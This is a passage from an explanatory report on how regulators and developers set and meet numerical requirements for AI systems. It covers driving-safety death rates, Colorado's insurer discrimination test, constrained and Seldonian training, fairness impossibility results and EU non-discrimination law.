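The ratio of selection rates is unstable when there are few applicants. If an employer selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman raises it to 1. The same ratio can also correspond to different gaps between the rates, depending on how selective the employer is. Rates of 3 and 4 percent give a ratio of 0.75, as do rates of 60 and 80 percent, but the gap is 1 percentage point in the first case and 20 in the second.

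### Deaths per hour in automated driving

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires them to be free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services, and leaves the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria. A footnote in the original 2022 text suggests one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), a figure that draws on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that they leave no unreasonable risk. The Commission has since amended the regulation.

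A manufacturer could hardly demonstrate such a low rate by test driving. If deaths occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁷ or more with 95 percent confidence, a fleet without a single death would need

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years to drive that many hours. If one death occurred, they would need about 47 million hours. A software update in the meantime could change the death rate.

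The regulation therefore relies on other evidence, including an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, simulation and reports from vehicles in service. It also sets numerical requirements that an engineer can test directly. In town and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If an obstruction hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

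For another vehicle that cuts in ahead, the limit comes from the physics of braking. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) at the moment of the cut-in exceeds

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the vehicle is closing the gap, β the strongest braking it can apply, ρ the delay before it starts to brake, and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. The regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds for an ordinary vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If passengers may be standing, the regulation assumes gentler braking of 2.4 m/s², and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds.

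This limit is easier to defend than the figure for deaths because anyone who accepts the braking assumptions can derive it. But it covers far fewer situations, so a vehicle can pass every scenario in the regulation and still kill someone in a situation the scenarios omit. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to generate further scenarios.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft let manufacturers define the acceptable level of safety for their own vehicles, and argued that authorities should set it. The footnote only partly answers this objection. A manufacturer may still depart from the suggested figure, but it must justify its alternative to the approval authority, which can compare it with the published figure.

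### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

In 2021 Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination by insurers. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), the law extends to algorithms, predictive models and external consumer data, which might include a life insurance applicant's credit history or shopping habits. Two years later the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a statistical test in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*.

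Insurers often don't know their applicants' race, so the draft requires them to estimate it from names and locations. They then fit a regression model to estimate how approval rates for Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander applicants differ from those for white applicants. They may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and the amount of cover. If a difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and at least 5 percentage points, they must investigate further. A parallel test for prices uses a threshold of 5 percent above the average premium rate.

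The 5-point minimum means that a very large insurer doesn't have to investigate a gap that is statistically significant but trivial. The significance test excludes gaps that could easily be due to chance, but it also excludes some serious gaps at small insurers. For example, if an insurer approves 24 of 30 Black applicants and 270 of 300 white applicants, the gap is 10 points, but a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the insurer can stop investigating. An insurer with the same rates and ten times as many applicants would have to continue.

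Errors in estimating race can also hide a gap. If a quarter of the people whom the method labels Black are white, and insurers approve them at the white rate, a true gap of 6 points appears as 4.5 points, which is below the trigger.

In the next stage, the insurer looks for the cause by fitting one model with all its variables and another that also includes estimated race, then comparing the coefficients, or weights, on each variable. If the coefficient of an external variable, such as a credit score, shows "any difference", the draft deems that variable unfairly discriminatory and requires the insurer to remedy it. The draft sets no tolerance for this difference. Adding race to a regression shifts the coefficient of almost any variable that correlates with race, even if only in the fourth decimal place, so nearly every external variable would fail at this stage.

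A ratio and a difference can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions. Approval rates of 80 and 90 percent have a ratio of 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but their 10-point gap exceeds Colorado's 5-point trigger. Selection rates of 3 and 4 percent fail the four-fifths rule, but their gap is only 1 point. The difference in points suits life insurance if insurers approve most applicants, and the ratio suits competitive hiring, where employers reject most applicants.

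The Colorado test is not yet in force. The draft dates from September 2023, and the American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version in June 2024, according to the law firm Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) already requires insurers to have systems for remedying racial discrimination that they detect through the regulator's quantitative tests, which the regulator has not yet adopted.

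The Colorado Division of Insurance has dealt with this gap by waiving part of insurers' annual reports. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), it excused life insurers from describing their quantitative testing in the reports for 2024 and 2025 but expected a description from then on. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a trade summary, the Division extended the waiver in June 2026 until it adopts testing rules, and the waiver now also covers car and health insurers. Insurers' other duties under the governance regulation still apply.

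### What fields with numbers have in common

| Rule | Quantity | Sample | Origin of the number | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Share of outputs free of 31 risks, at least 90% | At least 1,000 questions from the provider's own bank | The standard gives no derivation | Recommended standard that authorities can use when providers file services |
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of selection rates, at least 0.8 | The employer's applicants | Four federal bodies adopted it in 1978 | Guidance; a lower ratio is evidence of adverse impact |
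| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Deaths per hour, 10⁻⁷ | The footnote sets none | EU accident data | Indicative; manufacturers may justify another metric |
| Colorado draft | Significant gap of 5 points in approvals or 5% in premiums | Applications since the insurer began using external data | The draft gives no derivation | Not in force; would trigger further tests |

None of these numbers gives the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The four-fifths rule and the Colorado draft come closest in practice, since an employer or insurer that meets the threshold is less likely to face further questions. China's limits for sources and outputs most resemble a binding constraint, but they are part of a recommended standard.

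All four numbers are based on counts of events, such as a death, a rejected application or an answer that contains a listed risk, that people can identify without first deciding what is acceptable overall. The American and European numbers also depend on a comparison with a baseline. The four-fifths rule compares women with men or one ethnic group with another, the Colorado draft mostly compares minority applicants with white ones, and the driving figure compares automated vehicles with those already on the road. A regulator can then decide how much worse than the baseline a system may be, which is easier than deciding how many deaths or rejections are acceptable in absolute terms. China's 90 percent has no such baseline, and the standard gives no reason for choosing it over 85 or 95.

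Missing the number also rarely decides the outcome. An employer below the four-fifths threshold can defend its selection procedure, and a car manufacturer can propose another metric. A rough threshold does limited damage if an error leads at worst to an unnecessary investigation. It would be harder to justify if missing it meant an absolute ban, because a small change in the sample could then decide whether a product reached the market.

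Three of the rules also apply to a narrow activity, which fits the argument that the AI Act covers too many uses for a single figure. China's standard is the exception. It can set the same percentages for a homework assistant and a general chatbot because it fixes the percentages and the list of risks but lets each provider write the test questions. As a result, two companies can both report 92 percent even if one has tested its model much harder than the other.

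## How a numerical requirement is built into training

A developer who has a metric and a threshold can write the training problem as

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε

As before, x stands for the parameters, f for the loss and g for the metric. A regulator or the provider chooses the limit ε. For the hiring screen, g might be the gap between men's and women's selection rates, with ε = 0.05, or five percentage points. The constraint rules out any model with a larger gap, however accurate it is.

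Ordinary training software minimises a single quantity and has no place for a limit. Many developers therefore add the metric to the loss:

minimise f(x) + c·g(x)

The developer fixes the weight c before training. The limit ε no longer appears anywhere, so the developer has to try different weights until the gap is near 0.05.

### Why a fixed weight can miss the limit

If f and g are convex, or bowl-shaped, there is usually a weight for which the constrained solution also solves the penalised problem. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so there may be no such weight. Ramirez and colleagues show this with an example that can be solved by hand. The model has one parameter, x, between 0 and π/2. Its loss is cos x, which falls as x grows, and its metric is sin x, which rises. If the metric may not exceed 0.5, the best permitted value is x = π/6, where the metric is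 exactly 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. For any positive c, this curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. The curve equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

| Problem | Solution | Metric (limit 0.5) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, c below 1 | x = π/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty, c above 1 | x = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constraint | x = π/6 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

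The limit has no effect on training when the weight is below 1, and a weight above 1 pushes the metric past the limit to zero, which reduces performance unnecessarily. At exactly 1, the two ends are equally good, and π/6 is still worse than either.

Ramirez and colleagues chose that example because it fails, but they found much the same pattern when they trained a simple classifier. The data had two classes of equal size, and the model had to assign at least 70 percent of cases to class 0. They tried 20 weights between 0 and 100. With the 14 smallest, the share stayed at about 50 percent, and with the five largest, the model put practically every case in class 0. The remaining weight, 2.15, gave a share of 76 percent. A finer search might have come closer to 70, but each attempt requires training the model again.

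They also argue that a fixed penalty weakens accountability, because the developer finds out only after training whether the model meets the requirement, and can then easily relax the requirement or give it lower priority for a modest gain in performance. This is plausible inside a company, where the people who train a model also decide when it is good enough. It matters less to an outside authority, which has to test the finished model anyway. A penalised model that passes a sound test on fresh data meets the limit just as well as a constrained one.

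Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties are simpler to use and often good enough. They also consider penalties the better choice for a preference with no clear threshold, such as keeping a model small. Constrained problems can be harder to solve, and a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual way to solve the constrained problem keeps a weight but changes it as training proceeds. It uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

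L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ(g(x) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is called a multiplier. Training minimizes L over the model's parameters while maximizing it over λ. If the metric is above the limit, increasing λ raises L without bound, so a model that breaks the limit can't be the solution. If the metric is below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the best λ is zero and only the loss remains.

In practice the software alternates between the two searches:

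1. It measures the metric for the current model.
2. It updates the multiplier to λ + η(g(x) − ε), or to zero if the result is negative. The step size η is a number that the developer chooses.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce L, using the new multiplier.
4. It repeats these steps until the values settle.

Suppose the allowed gap is 0.05, the measured gap is 0.12 and the step size is 0.5. The multiplier rises by 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 0.035, for example from 0.200 to 0.235, and the next parameter update puts more weight on closing the gap. If the gap later drops to 0.03, the multiplier falls by 0.01. It stops changing when the gap is exactly 0.05.

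The developer still has to choose η, but it changes how fast the multiplier moves, not the target. When Ramirez and colleagues repeated the 70 percent test with this method, 15 of 20 step sizes brought the share to within a quarter of a point of the target. The other five were too small to reach it in the time allowed. Accuracy was about 80 percent, which is the best possible result because if a model puts 70 percent of cases in one of two equal-sized classes, at least 20 percent must be wrong. Three of the 15 runs ended at 69.75 percent, which an engineer would normally accept but which is below the limit. The method added about 5 percent to the training time.

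In an early demonstration, *A Lagrangian Dual Framework for Deep Neural Networks with Constraints*, Fioretto, Mak and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the state of power grids, subject to physical laws and operating limits. On the largest grid, the average error in predicted voltage was 28 percent without constraints, 3.1 percent with a fixed penalty weight of 1 and 0.06 percent with adjusted multipliers. They did not tune the fixed weight, so the comparison probably understates how well penalties can work.

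The final multiplier also measures how much the loss would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. If it settles at 0.225, relaxing the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would reduce the loss by roughly 0.225 × 0.01 = 0.00225. A regulator could use such figures to see whether a stricter threshold would make a model much less accurate. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) used multipliers to see for whom a requirement was hard to meet. They trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and set a separate constraint for each person requiring that a change in recorded gender barely affect the prediction. Non-white people, people born outside the United States and married people were over-represented among those with the largest multipliers.

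This plain method can also fail, and in the cosine example it never settles. While λ is small, x moves towards π/2, where the violation pushes λ up. Once λ is large enough, x moves back towards 0 and λ falls again. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a term that grows with the square of the violation, which can stop this oscillation. With an equivalent update rule, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. The methods in the humancompatible-train library are also all more elaborate than the plain one.

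### Why selection rates need a smooth substitute

Training adjusts parameters by following a gradient, which indicates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the quantity of interest. A selection rate has no useful gradient because it is a count divided by a total. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and a woman's score is 0.480. A small change to the parameters might raise her score to 0.481, but the screen would still reject her and the selection rate would stay the same. When her score crosses 0.5, the rate for 100 women jumps by one percentage point. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the parameters.

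A smooth measure, such as the average score in each group, can replace the count during training, but a model can satisfy this substitute and still violate the real requirement. Suppose a model gives each of 100 women a score of 0.45, while 45 of 100 men get 1 and the other 55 get 0. The average score is 0.45 in both groups, so the substitute shows no gap. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the screen selects 45 men and no women.

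*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses the smooth substitute only where it is needed, which is in adjusting the model's parameters, because that step requires a gradient. Updating the multiplier requires only the value of the metric, so the true count can be used there. In the example above, the true gap of 45 points would keep raising the multiplier even though the average scores matched. The larger multiplier gives the smooth substitute more weight in training until the true count meets the limit.

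Many legal and commercial requirements fit this approach because they limit how often a model gives a particular answer for a particular group of people. Cotter and colleagues list equal selection rates, equal error rates, a minimum accuracy for every group, and a rule that a new model must select each group at least as often as the model it replaces.

They also found that a limit on the difference between two rates usually gives more reasonable results than a limit on their ratio. Suppose a rule allows each group's false positive rate to reach 125 percent of the overall rate. The limit is 5 percent if the overall rate is 4 percent, and 10 percent if the overall rate is 8 percent, so training can satisfy the rule by making more mistakes about everyone. The four-fifths rule has a similar property, since the gap it allows grows with the selection rate. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies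 can't do much to exploit this, but a lender might.

Requiring equal results can also backfire if one group is harder to predict than another, because the only way to equalise accuracy may be to make the model useless for both. In such cases, Cotter and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum accuracy for each group instead.

Their mathematical guarantee covers only a randomised model, which draws one of several models by chance for each decision. With one constraint, two models are enough. In the cosine example, using x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average metric of 0.5, which meets the limit. The average loss is also 0.5, much better than the 0.87 of the best single solution. But half the decisions then come from a model whose metric is twice the limit. In hiring, an applicant's result could depend on which model the software drew, and an employer might find that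 hard to defend. Cotter and colleagues also describe ways to produce a single model, but without the guarantee.

### What a developer can promise about new data

So far the metric has been computed on the training data. A flexible model can memorise those cases and satisfy the constraint on them, but may still violate it on new ones. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), a follow-up to Cotter and colleagues' work, reduces this problem by using two data sets. The software adjusts the parameters on one and updates the multiplier on the other, so the multiplier keeps rising if the model satisfies the constraint only on the cases it has memorised.

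Chamon and Ribeiro asked how much data a developer needs before a constraint carries over to new cases. Suppose that the developer finds the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the constraints on the sample. The result holds if the number of cases N from each population that the objective or a constraint refers to, such as women applicants, is at least

N ≥ C × (d + ln(1/δ)) / τ²

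Here d measures how flexible the type of model is, and C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's loss is then within τ of the lowest loss any permitted model could achieve, and its metric exceeds the limit by at most τ.

This result has the same form as the classical one for training without constraints, so adding a requirement does not fundamentally change how much data learning takes. Reducing τ from two points to one takes four times as many cases. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent has a smaller effect, since it only increases ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 4.6, which hardly matters when d is large. The result also allows a small violation of the requirement, so a developer who must keep the gap below 5 points and can achieve a tolerance of 1 point should train with a limit of 4.

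The formula can't certify a particular hiring screen because Chamon and Ribeiro don't give a value for C, and for a large neural network d can exceed the number of cases available. The result also assumes that the developer can solve the constrained problem, which is difficult for neural networks. A second theorem covers a version of the multiplier method and guarantees a single model, with no random draws. But it requires convex losses that change without sudden jumps, so it doesn't apply to raw selection counts. *AL-CoLe* (2025) extends this work with an augmented Lagrangian and proves that, under its own assumptions, enough data can bring the result arbitrarily close to the best permitted model.

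### Testing a candidate and possibly returning nothing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), take a different approach, which works however flexible the model is. They place the requirement on the training procedure as a whole:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the complete data set and a(D) is the model the procedure produces from it. Such a procedure is called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who uses probabilities to make predictions about society.

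UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, describes a basic version:

1. The software splits the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. It uses the candidate data to find a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the test in the next step. Because such predictions tend to be too optimistic, the tutorial doubles the margin of error at this stage.
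3. It measures the metric on the safety data and adds a margin of error. If the total is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the last step, so the developer can choose the candidate by any method, including a fixed penalty, as long as the choice doesn't use the safety data. How to divide the data is an open question. UMass's *Safety Test* uses 40 percent for the candidate and 60 percent for the test, and calls the split arbitrary. A larger safety set gives a smaller margin of error but leaves less data for finding a good model. *SNPL* (2025) avoids the split by using all the data for both purposes.

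Thomas and colleagues applied their approach to entrance exam scores and later grades from 43,303 students in Brazil. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*. The Seldonian version had to keep this difference within 0.05 with about 95 percent confidence, and it returned a model that did so.

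The limit can also be set relative to an existing system. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues required that a new insulin policy not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar compared with the initial policy. If the procedure finds no solution, the patient stays on the current treatment. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a precursor of the 2019 paper, recommends this fallback wherever a system is already in place. It also notes that a procedure that never returned a solution would satisfy the definition, so developers must also judge a method by how often it produces a useful model.

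This formulation separates two numbers that legal texts often conflate. The limit ε sets how much undesirable behaviour is acceptable, and δ sets how often the procedure may wrongly approve a model that exceeds ε. A rule that specifies only "at most 5 percent" fixes ε and lets the developer choose δ.

The probability describes all runs of the procedure, including those that return no model. With δ = 0.05, if a developer collected 100 fresh data sets and ran the procedure on each, at most about five runs should return a model that breaks the limit. The failure rate among returned models can be higher than 5 percent. If 90 runs return nothing and ten return a model, five of those ten could break the limit without contradicting the guarantee. An authority that sees only released models would therefore also need to know how often the procedure found no solution.

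### How many cases the test needs

Thomas and colleagues name Hoeffding's inequality as one way to calculate the margin of error. It applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, including a violation that either happens or doesn't. If a developer tests n independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true rate ≤ measured rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, the margin is

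√(ln 20 / 2,000) = √(2.996 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. To certify that the true violation rate is below 5 percent, the developer has to measure a rate of about 1 percent, which means at most 11 violations in 1,000 cases. Even a model with a true rate of 1 percent would fail this test about three times in ten.

| Violations measured in the test | Cases needed to certify a rate below 5% |
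|---|---|
| 0% | 600 |
| 1% | 940 |
| 2% | 1,700 |
| 3% | 3,700 |
| 4% | 15,000 |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it makes no assumption about how the values are distributed. The University of Massachusetts tutorial instead uses Student's t, a standard formula that assumes the average of the measurements is roughly normally distributed. With that formula, the developer could accept 39 violations in 1,000 cases. Thomas and colleagues call procedures that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian" because the guaranteed probability is then only approximate. For simple yes-or-no violations, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution avoids the approximation and allows about 38. Most of the gap between 1 percent and 5 percent therefore comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, and a rule that demanded 95 percent confidence without naming a method would give developers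 considerable discretion over how many violations to accept.

Requirements that compare groups need more data. Suppose the developer tests 500 women and 500 men and wants to show that women's selection rate is no more than 5 points below men's. Hoeffding's margin for the difference is 7.7 points, so the screen would fail even if the measured rates were identical. With a measured gap of zero, the screen would need about 1,200 people in each group to pass. If a group contributes only 50 cases, the margin for that group's rate alone is 17 points.

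Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 unacceptable models and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this, but the margin for 1,000 cases then grows to 5.5 percentage points, so no model could be certified as having a violation rate below 5 percent, even with no violations in the test.

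### What the calculation takes for granted

The certificate covers only the metric in the formula, so it can't correct for prejudice in the supervisors' ratings behind that metric. The same problem arises with language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian test to a chatbot's harmfulness, using a cost function learned from people's judgements of its answers. The test limits the average cost that this function assigns, so the guarantee doesn't cover any harm that the function doesn't detect.

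The safety data must also resemble the cases the model will handle in use. An employer that tests a screen on applicants for office jobs learns little about how it treats warehouse applicants. Applicants may also change how they write their CVs once they know that software reads them, and the mix of applicants may shift with the labour market. Some versions of the test allow for a change in the mix of groups, but the developer must specify the size of that change, or a limit on it, in advance.

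Finally, these methods assume that whoever has to meet the requirement controls the training. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the models it returns but can't regulate a model trained by someone else. An employer that buys a finished hiring screen can still run the safety test on its own applicants. If the screen fails the test, the employer can't retrain it and must reject it, alter its outputs or ask the supplier for another one.

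## Duties that conflict with one another or resist a formula

Training under several constraints can succeed only if at least one model meets them all. For some combinations of fairness metrics, no useful model does. The conflict follows from arithmetic, so a better training algorithm can't remove it.

### Fairness criteria that exclude one another

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three properties of scores such as the estimated probability that an applicant will do a job well. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance for women and men alike. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who would do well, and also among people who would not. The paper proves that scores can have all three properties only if prediction is perfect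 or the groups have the same share of people who would do well (the base rate).

The core of the argument takes two lines. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its able members and x the average score of the others. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If two groups have the same x and y but differ in p, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every score is certain and correct. In the hiring example, the base rates are 40 percent for women and 60 percent for men. If suitable applicants average 0.7 in both groups, unsuitable applicants must average 0.20 among women and 0.45 among men, which is more than twice as high. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a panel of interviewers.

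Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. The occasion was a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova connected the two claims with an identity:

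FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. The false negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. Suppose that precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

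| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Others labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A precision of 0.8 means one wrong label for every four correct ones. The first group has more correct labels, so it also has more wrong ones, and it has fewer people who could be wrongly labeled. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica's and Northpointe's findings were therefore compatible.

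Unequal error rates can change how long people spend in prison. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If the two sentences differ by 12 months, people in the first group of the table who would not have reoffended serve on average 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months longer than their counterparts in the second.

### What the proofs leave possible

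A system can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal miss rates across groups with different base rates unless it makes no false positives. If a regulator required all three, the multipliers in constrained training would keep rising, and a Seldonian procedure given enough data would almost always return no solution. Training with fixed penalties would still produce a model, but the developer's choice of weights would determine which requirement it failed to meet.

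Equal selection rates can conflict with equal error rates too. If the error rates match, then

gap in selection rates = (share of able selected − share of unsuitable selected) × gap in base rates

For the hiring screen this is (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.10, the ten-point gap that makes it fail the four-fifths rule.

These results concern exact equality, but a law could allow some tolerance. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the data must come ever closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. But a moderate tolerance can be enough. In the hiring example, calibrated scores could average 0.7 for able women and 0.8 for able men, and 0.2 for other women and 0.3 for other men. These scores would satisfy a rule that allowed gaps of ten points. A five-point rule would require much more accurate scores, with able women averaging at least 0.85.

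Meeting two requirements together may involve a trade-off that meeting either alone does not. The hiring screen could keep its error rates equal and still reach a selection ratio of 0.8 if it were less selective. It would then accept more unsuitable people, about 17 out of 100 instead of 10.

Alternatively, a legislature or developer can rank the requirements, making one a constraint and only reporting the others. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend which should come first. None of the laws described so far requires all these criteria at once, so the proofs show a conflict between metrics, which becomes a conflict between duties only if different authorities require different metrics.

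The base rates may also be wrong. Records of reoffending usually count arrests, so if the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, part of the measured difference comes from policing. The arithmetic still holds for the recorded data, but the groups' actual behaviour might differ less than the records suggest.

### Why EU courts have avoided a fixed threshold

European discrimination law leaves the choice of metric to judges. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that this is deliberate and calls the approach "contextual equality". In an indirect discrimination case, where a neutral rule harms a protected group, the claimant has to identify the disadvantaged group and a suitable comparison group, and show that the rule causes a "particular disadvantage". The defendant can then try to justify the rule. Courts decide each of these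 points on the facts of the case.

Courts have defined comparison groups differently, which makes this hard to program. In *Jyske Finans*, a customer objected to an extra identity check for car loan applicants from outside the EU. The European Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin, because it could not presume that each country has only one ethnic origin. A Swedish court accepted that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, but found the requirement justified. A developer who has to define the groups before training would not know which approach a court will take.

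Judges rarely state how large a disadvantage must be, and instead use phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. Wachter and colleagues found a few cases with figures. The Court of Justice saw likely discrimination where women made up 80, 87, 87.9 and 89 percent of the people a rule affected, and one of its advisers thought 60 percent would probably not be enough. A smaller disparity can be enough if it has lasted a long time. The European Court of Human Rights also accepted a lower share in a case about Roma children in Czech special schools, because Roma made up only about 2 percent of the population.

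These percentages measure women's share of the people harmed, not the ratio of selection rates. The hiring screen rejects 70 women and 60 men, so women are 54 percent of those rejected. The adviser considered even 60 percent too low, yet these decisions fail the four-fifths rule in the United States.

Wachter and colleagues criticise tests that depend on whether the protected group forms a majority of those harmed, because these protect small groups least. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, and a new rule harms all 10 black employees. If the rule also harms 10 white employees, black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed, and the company passes. Under a test of equal selection rates, the company would pass only if the rule harmed all 100 white employees as well.

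### Conditional demographic disparity

As an alternative, Wachter and colleagues propose a statistic that compares people who share some relevant characteristic R, such as a qualification. Let D_R be the protected group's share of the rejected people with that characteristic, and A_R its share of the accepted ones. Conditional demographic disparity exists if

D_R > A_R

An example comes from a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, and the apparent bias against women disappeared when men and women were compared within departments. The public data for six departments show the same pattern.

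| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | D − A, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | −9 |
| B | 60% | 68% | −1 |
| C | 37% | 34% | +3 |
| D | 33% | 35% | −2 |
| E | 28% | 24% | +4 |
| F | 6% | 7% | −5 |
| All six together | 44% | 30% | +14 |

The last column subtracts women's share of admissions from their share of rejections, so a positive number means women did worse. The average across the six departments, weighted by number of applicants, is −2 points, compared with +14 when the departments are combined. Departments C and E still show a small disparity. Wachter and colleagues warn that anyone who searches every subgroup will find some disparity by chance, even in an unbiased system. They therefore want the statistic to report the size of disparities without giving a pass or a fail.

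The result depends heavily on the choice of R. Conditioning on department is reasonable when asking whether admissions staff favoured men, but not when asking why the departments that attracted women had so few places. A bad choice can hide the discrimination completely. Several of the Court of Justice's cases concerned rules that treated part-time workers worse than full-time ones, and most part-time workers were women. An analyst who compared only people with the same working hours would find no disparity between the sexes, because the rules treated part-time men and women alike.

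An engineer could turn the statistic into a constraint by limiting its average to, say, 2 points. Wachter and colleagues oppose fixing thresholds in code because this would move a decision from judges to developers. They want the statistic to serve as standard evidence for courts to interpret. Developers could also use it to check their own systems.

Refusing to set a threshold leaves the decision with the developer and makes it harder to see, because every released model already has some disparity, whether or not its developer wrote down a limit. Wachter and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that too much flexibility would let would-be discriminators pick whichever metric suits them. They also point out that people may never learn that an algorithm has treated them worse, so courts can't rely on victims to sue. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*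 (2023) considers the same question for equal selection rates and conditional demographic disparity.

Discrimination law is mostly enforced after someone complains, but the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, and document how they measured it, before release. A provider therefore needs a working metric before any court has considered the context, and can't be sure a court will later use the same one.

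### Whether the developer may use protected attributes

Keeping the gap between two groups within a limit requires data on who belongs to which group. EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The supplier of the hiring screen can therefore use applicants' sex on an ordinary legal basis, but needs special permission to use their ethnicity.

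Article 4a of the AI Act grants that permission on strict conditions, shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the provider must be unable to do this adequately with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The provider must pseudonymise the data, restrict access to them and keep them from other parties. It must also record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

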